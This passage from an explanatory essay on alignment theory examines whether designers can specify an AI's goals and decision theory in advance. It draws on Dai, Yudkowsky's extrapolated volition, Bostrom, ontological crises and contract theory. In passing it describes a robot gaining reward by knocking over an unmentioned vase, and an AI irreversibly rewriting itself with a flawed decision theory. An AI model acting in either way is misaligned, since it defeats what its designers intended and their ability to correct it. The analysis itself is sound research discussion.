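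The trouble is that nobody has written this procedure down. The only known machine that runs it is humanity. Dai considers training an AI to imitate how people do philosophy, and divides the work into three parts:

1. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
2. They evaluate the ones they have.
3. What they have heard changes how they do the first two.

Dai thinks the second part might not be too hard to learn from examples. The first is much harder because there is little training data, and so is the third, because the changes happen in people's heads, where nobody can record them. Designers could train only the evaluator and have a computer search for arguments it rates highly, but he sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe in the long run. Without understanding the original process, designers also couldn't tell whether their imitation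 would eventually reach different conclusions.

A more optimistic commenter suggested that designers could build a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning, and see whether the models came to accept one another's answers and those of people reasoning in protected conditions. Dai replied that all the models might fail on some class of problems that nobody had discovered, so nobody would know to test for it. He thought it less risky to gather the best researchers and philosophers somewhere safe, with no time pressure, and let them decide what to hand over to other processes. That would be hard to arrange while companies were racing to build AI.

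Dai still thinks an AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. Any theory people choose now might have a flaw that others can exploit, and he would rather put superhuman amounts of computation into finding such flaws than into following one theory. But he considers bad philosophy a serious risk. He worries more about subtle mistakes, such as the AI weakening its bargaining position by simulating a rival for too long, than about the AI settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT.

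Neither Yudkowsky's proposal nor Dai's can be carried out yet. Yudkowsky wants people to solve the relevant problems first, but Dai pointed out in the 2012 discussion that each step forward seemed to reveal more of them. Dai wants designers to understand philosophy well enough to build a system that does it properly, which may be at least as hard as solving the problems themselves.

Later proposals try to rely on less foresight. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a process in which philosophers evaluate AIs and pick out some that are better at philosophy than any living person. Those AIs then evaluate the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if judges can recognise philosophical ability greater than their own. This is harder in ethics than in chess, because a weak chess player can identify a stronger one by losing to them, and ethics has no comparable test.

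A second proposal in the same piece comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions with verifiable answers, and then ask that one about philosophy. But two systems could do equally well on every verifiable question and disagree about the rest. Suppose both predict perfectly how an injured insect will behave, but only one thinks the insect's suffering matters. Developers couldn't work out which to believe by testing the predictions. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AIs' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, maths and science.

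### Whether capable AIs would agree

Yudkowsky and Dai both write as though there are right answers to find. Another participant in the discussion of Tyre's question thought that decision theory was probably more like values than beliefs about the world, and that very intelligent agents might therefore disagree about it. He pointed out that a CDT agent and an agent using evidential decision theory would modify themselves into different programs.

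A third participant doubted this because he expected greater intelligence to lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The first agreed that a CDT agent would change itself to cooperate with some copies, but said the two successors would still behave differently. Someone added that a CDT agent would have no reason to make itself cooperate with an identical agent too far away for any signal to ever reach.

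The third participant accepted that agents might not all converge, but said the same was true of beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 10% likely, Ben thinks it is 90% likely, and both see evidence that is a thousand times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Ann's probability rises to about 99.1% and Ben's to about 99.99%. Only someone who started at exactly zero, like the AI that assumed it had no rivals, would never move. Agents converge if their starting points are of the right kind. He guessed that the minds people build will all fall into one class that converges on decision theory, but he wasn't confident and said nobody had studied it.

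If he is wrong, designers can't learn which successor to want just by predicting the successor. One team might start with causal decision theory and another with evidential decision theory. If each correctly predicts what its system would become and writes that program, the teams will get different programs, and neither can fault the other's prediction.

The participant who compared decision theory to values suggested that designers might avoid choosing a decision theory too early by building an AI that is "decision-theoretically corrigible" (*corrigible* means that it lets people correct it). The AI would try to avoid actions that make sense only under a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help them work out which theory they accept. He had no opinion on whether this was more promising for decision theory than for values. This approach requires less of designers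 than choosing a theory, but they would still need to build an AI that could tell which of its actions were controversial.

### Specifying a process instead of an outcome

Designers who don't know the right goals could try to specify how the AI should find them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and difficult to specify. It recommends ideal preference theories, which hold that what is good for people depends on what they would want under better conditions, such as being fully informed.

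Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. He illustrates it with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but you know it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but he would choose box B if he knew what you know. Yudkowsky calls that informed choice Fred's *volition*.

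For humanity as a whole, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act only where those wishes agreed. Designers write this process without predicting its result. Even excellent programmers couldn't write the result directly, because they don't know what people would want after learning things nobody knows yet.

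The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity* in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers choose a way of finding the standard the AI should follow, rather than the standard itself, and leave part of the reasoning to the AI. Bostrom argues that people have changed their minds about morality so often that they are probably still making serious mistakes, and that designers who wrote today's views into a powerful AI might make those mistakes permanent. He thinks people should leave as much of this work as they can to a superintelligent AI, since it should reason better than they do.

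Bostrom considers treating decision theory in the same way. Designers could tell the AI to use whichever theory they would have told it to use if they had thought about it long and hard. But the AI has to make decisions while it works out which theory that is, so it also needs an interim theory. If the interim theory is bad, the AI might do something irreversible before it finishes, such as permanently rewriting itself to use a flawed theory. As a precaution, Bostrom suggests a deliberately simple interim theory that ignores exotic considerations. This partly answers Tyre's question. The AI might be able to correct its decision theory, but designers still have to write an interim one good enough to keep it from making an irreversible mistake first.

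A main objection to all such proposals is that the answer may depend on choices about how the process is run, such as the order in which someone learns the facts. Suppose designers want to know what Dana would think about eating meat if she were better informed. If she reads about animal suffering first, she might become a vegetarian and find the arguments about farming communities weak. If she reads about the communities first, she might come to see farming as a way of life worth protecting and discount the arguments about suffering. Both versions of Dana end up knowing the same facts, and the instruction to "extrapolate what Dana would want" doesn't specify which one the AI should listen to.

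Designers also have to decide whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them, and how much agreement is enough. They could ask people which settings they would choose after more reflection, but that reflection would need its own settings. At some point designers must write down some settings without deriving them from this process.

The best defence of this approach is that designers may need to get less right. If most reasonable settings gave similar answers, a small mistake in the settings would do little damage, whereas a small mistake in a directly written goal might do a lot. Dana, for example, might reach the same view after enough reading, whatever order she read in. But nobody has shown that people's extrapolated wishes behave like this. Designers would be using the process because they don't know the right answer, so they couldn't find out by comparing the process's answer with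 it. Yudkowsky himself said in the 2018 exchange that nobody should attempt extrapolated volition with their first highly capable AI.

### When a better model has no place for the goal

Even designers who know exactly what they want may have to express it in terms that turn out not to fit the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their model of the world. The set of things a model contains is its *ontology*. If an agent replaces its model with a more accurate one, its goal may refer to something the new model doesn't include. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can make plans.

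Suppose the warehouse robot's map contains five permanent aisles, and one of its goals is "keep aisle 3 clear". The robot later learns that the shelves stand on rails and that workers slide them about to open a gap wherever they need one. Its new model contains shelves, rails and floor, but no permanent aisles. "Aisle 3" might now mean any of these:

- The third gap from the door
- The gap between the third and fourth shelves, wherever they are
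- The strip of floor where aisle 3 used to be

While the shelves stayed still, these were all the same place, so the robot can't tell from past experience which one its goal was about. That depends on why engineers added the goal, and the goal as written doesn't include the reason. If they added it because aisle 3 led to a fire exit, they meant the strip of floor. If they added it to let workers reach the goods on the third and fourth shelves, they meant the gap between those shelves.

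De Blanc looked for a general procedure for carrying a goal over to a new model. One approach is to find a translation between the two models that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible, and then use it to translate the utilities. If the translation treats a state $t$ of the new model as corresponding to each old state $s$ with weight $\phi(s \mid t)$, then its utility is

$$U_{\text{new}}(t) = \sum_s \phi(s \mid t)\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

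Suppose "aisle 3 is clear" is worth 1 and "aisle 3 is blocked" is worth 0. An arrangement of shelves that corresponds 70% to the first and 30% to the second has a utility of 0.7.

In the warehouse, such a procedure would probably favour the strip of floor, because the floor stays where it is, as the old model predicted the aisle would. Agreement between predictions doesn't show why the engineers wanted the aisle clear, so the procedure could give the wrong answer. The strip of floor is the right choice if they were thinking of the fire exit, but not if they were thinking of the goods.

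These engineers could at least answer if the robot asked, but designers of more capable systems might not be able to. Suppose an AI's goal is to protect every person, and it learns how to make an exact copy of someone's mind. Does deleting the copy an hour later kill a person? The designers wrote "person" when nobody could copy a mind, and they may disagree about the answer. *Embedded Agency* lists ontological crises like this one among its open problems. It also describes the successor's difficulty in learning the goals of an agent that is less intelligent, open to manipulation and "not even using the right ontology".

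Designers who wanted to write the successor's goal directly would therefore need the successor's better model of the world, to express the goal in terms of what the world contains. Engineers who knew about the rails could write "keep the floor in front of the fire exit clear", but without that knowledge they had no reason to write anything except "aisle 3". If they instead predicted how the robot would translate its own goal, they would learn only what the initial system's translation rule produces, which might be the wrong gap.

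### What contract theory adds

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A *complete contract* states what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are nearly always *incomplete*, because the parties can't think of everything, writing down every case costs too much, and a court can't always verify what happened. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract between the designer and the AI. When the designer leaves something out, the AI can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

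Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot loses nothing by knocking it over, because the designer never mentioned vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk round it, knowing that employers don't want their belongings broken and that the law may hold people responsible for damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work as well as they do because culture and law fill the gaps, and they propose research into AI that could use this outside knowledge in the same way.

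This would help more with the vase than with the copied mind, because culture and law contain a settled answer about other people's vases but not about deleting copies of people. Culture and law also change, so an AI that had learned the norms of one decade might apply them wrongly in the next.

One result in this field seems to help designers who can't describe the future. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that parties who can't describe future situations in advance may still be able to do as well as they could with a complete contract, but they need to be able to assign probabilities to their possible payoffs.

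Suppose a warehouse company wants an engineering firm to build an upgrade next year, but neither can describe it yet because it will depend on what the company is storing by then. Both expect exactly one upgrade to be worthwhile, and expect it to be worth $100,000 to the company and cost the firm $40,000 to build. They can agree now on a price of $70,000 for "the upgrade with those payoffs" and describe it next year, when both can see which one it is. Each gains $30,000, the same as if they had described the upgrade at the start.

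The company might be tempted to name a more expensive upgrade instead. Since the firm also knows the true payoffs, the contract can have each party report them and let each challenge the other's report. A party that reports falsely pays a penalty. Economists have designed procedures of this kind in which telling the truth is best for both.

The earlier threshold for prewriting a planner required the same sort of foresight. The engineers needed to know how often the robot would meet a surprise and what each outcome was worth, but not what the surprise would be. Maskin and Tirole's result therefore weakens the argument from novelty, because designers may still have been able to make good arrangements for the plastic strips even if nobody foresaw them.

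But the result depends on several conditions, and designers of AI meet them only in part.

*The parties can forecast their payoffs.* Warehouse engineers can do this roughly, because they know what a late delivery costs. Designers can't put a value on deleting a copied mind if they don't know whether it is harmless or a killing, even when they can predict how often it will happen.

*The designers recognise the payoffs when the time comes.* Engineers who see the plastic strips know immediately that they want the robot to go through them. But they may not be able to judge a plan that is too complicated for them, and waiting alone won't settle a philosophical question.

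A fine gives the engineering firm a reason to be honest because the firm already wants money before it signs a contract. An AI cares about a penalty only if its designers have made it care, and they then need to know that it will still care after it modifies itself, which a court can't guarantee.

*The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate.* Maskin and Tirole show that the result can survive renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse. Designers often want to be able to renegotiate, because they hope to correct the AI's goals when they discover a mistake.

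The first condition matters most here. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the parties can do without descriptions because they already know what the outcomes are worth to them. Designers facing an ontological crisis or an unsolved question in ethics may have a complete description of what is happening and still not know what it is worth.

### What each position assumes

The positions differ less in how much foresight they need overall than in what they need designers to know.

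| Position | Situations the AI will meet | Successor's code | Successor's properties | Right goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original objection | Everything that affects the result | Known, or designers can work it out | Follow from the code | Known, and the successor has them |
| Write a fixed learner instead | Their general kind, and how long there is to learn | Unknown | It will learn what it needs to in time | Known |
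| The reply from novelty | Some are unforeseeable | Unknown | Some, such as avoiding walls | Usually taken for granted |
| Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Enough to write true axioms about them | Unknown | Every rewrite raises expected utility | Known, as a formula |
| Yudkowsky (2012) | Need not be known in full | Unknown | It modifies itself without losing its goals | Designers know how to settle the philosophical questions involved |
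| Dai | Need not be known | Unknown | It does philosophy well | Unknown |
| Extrapolated volition and indirect normativity | Need not be known | Unknown | It carries out the process correctly | Unknown, but designers know which process to trust |
| Maskin and Tirole, applied to AI | Only the probabilities of the payoffs | Unknown | It responds to penalties as the contract expects | Known, as payoffs |
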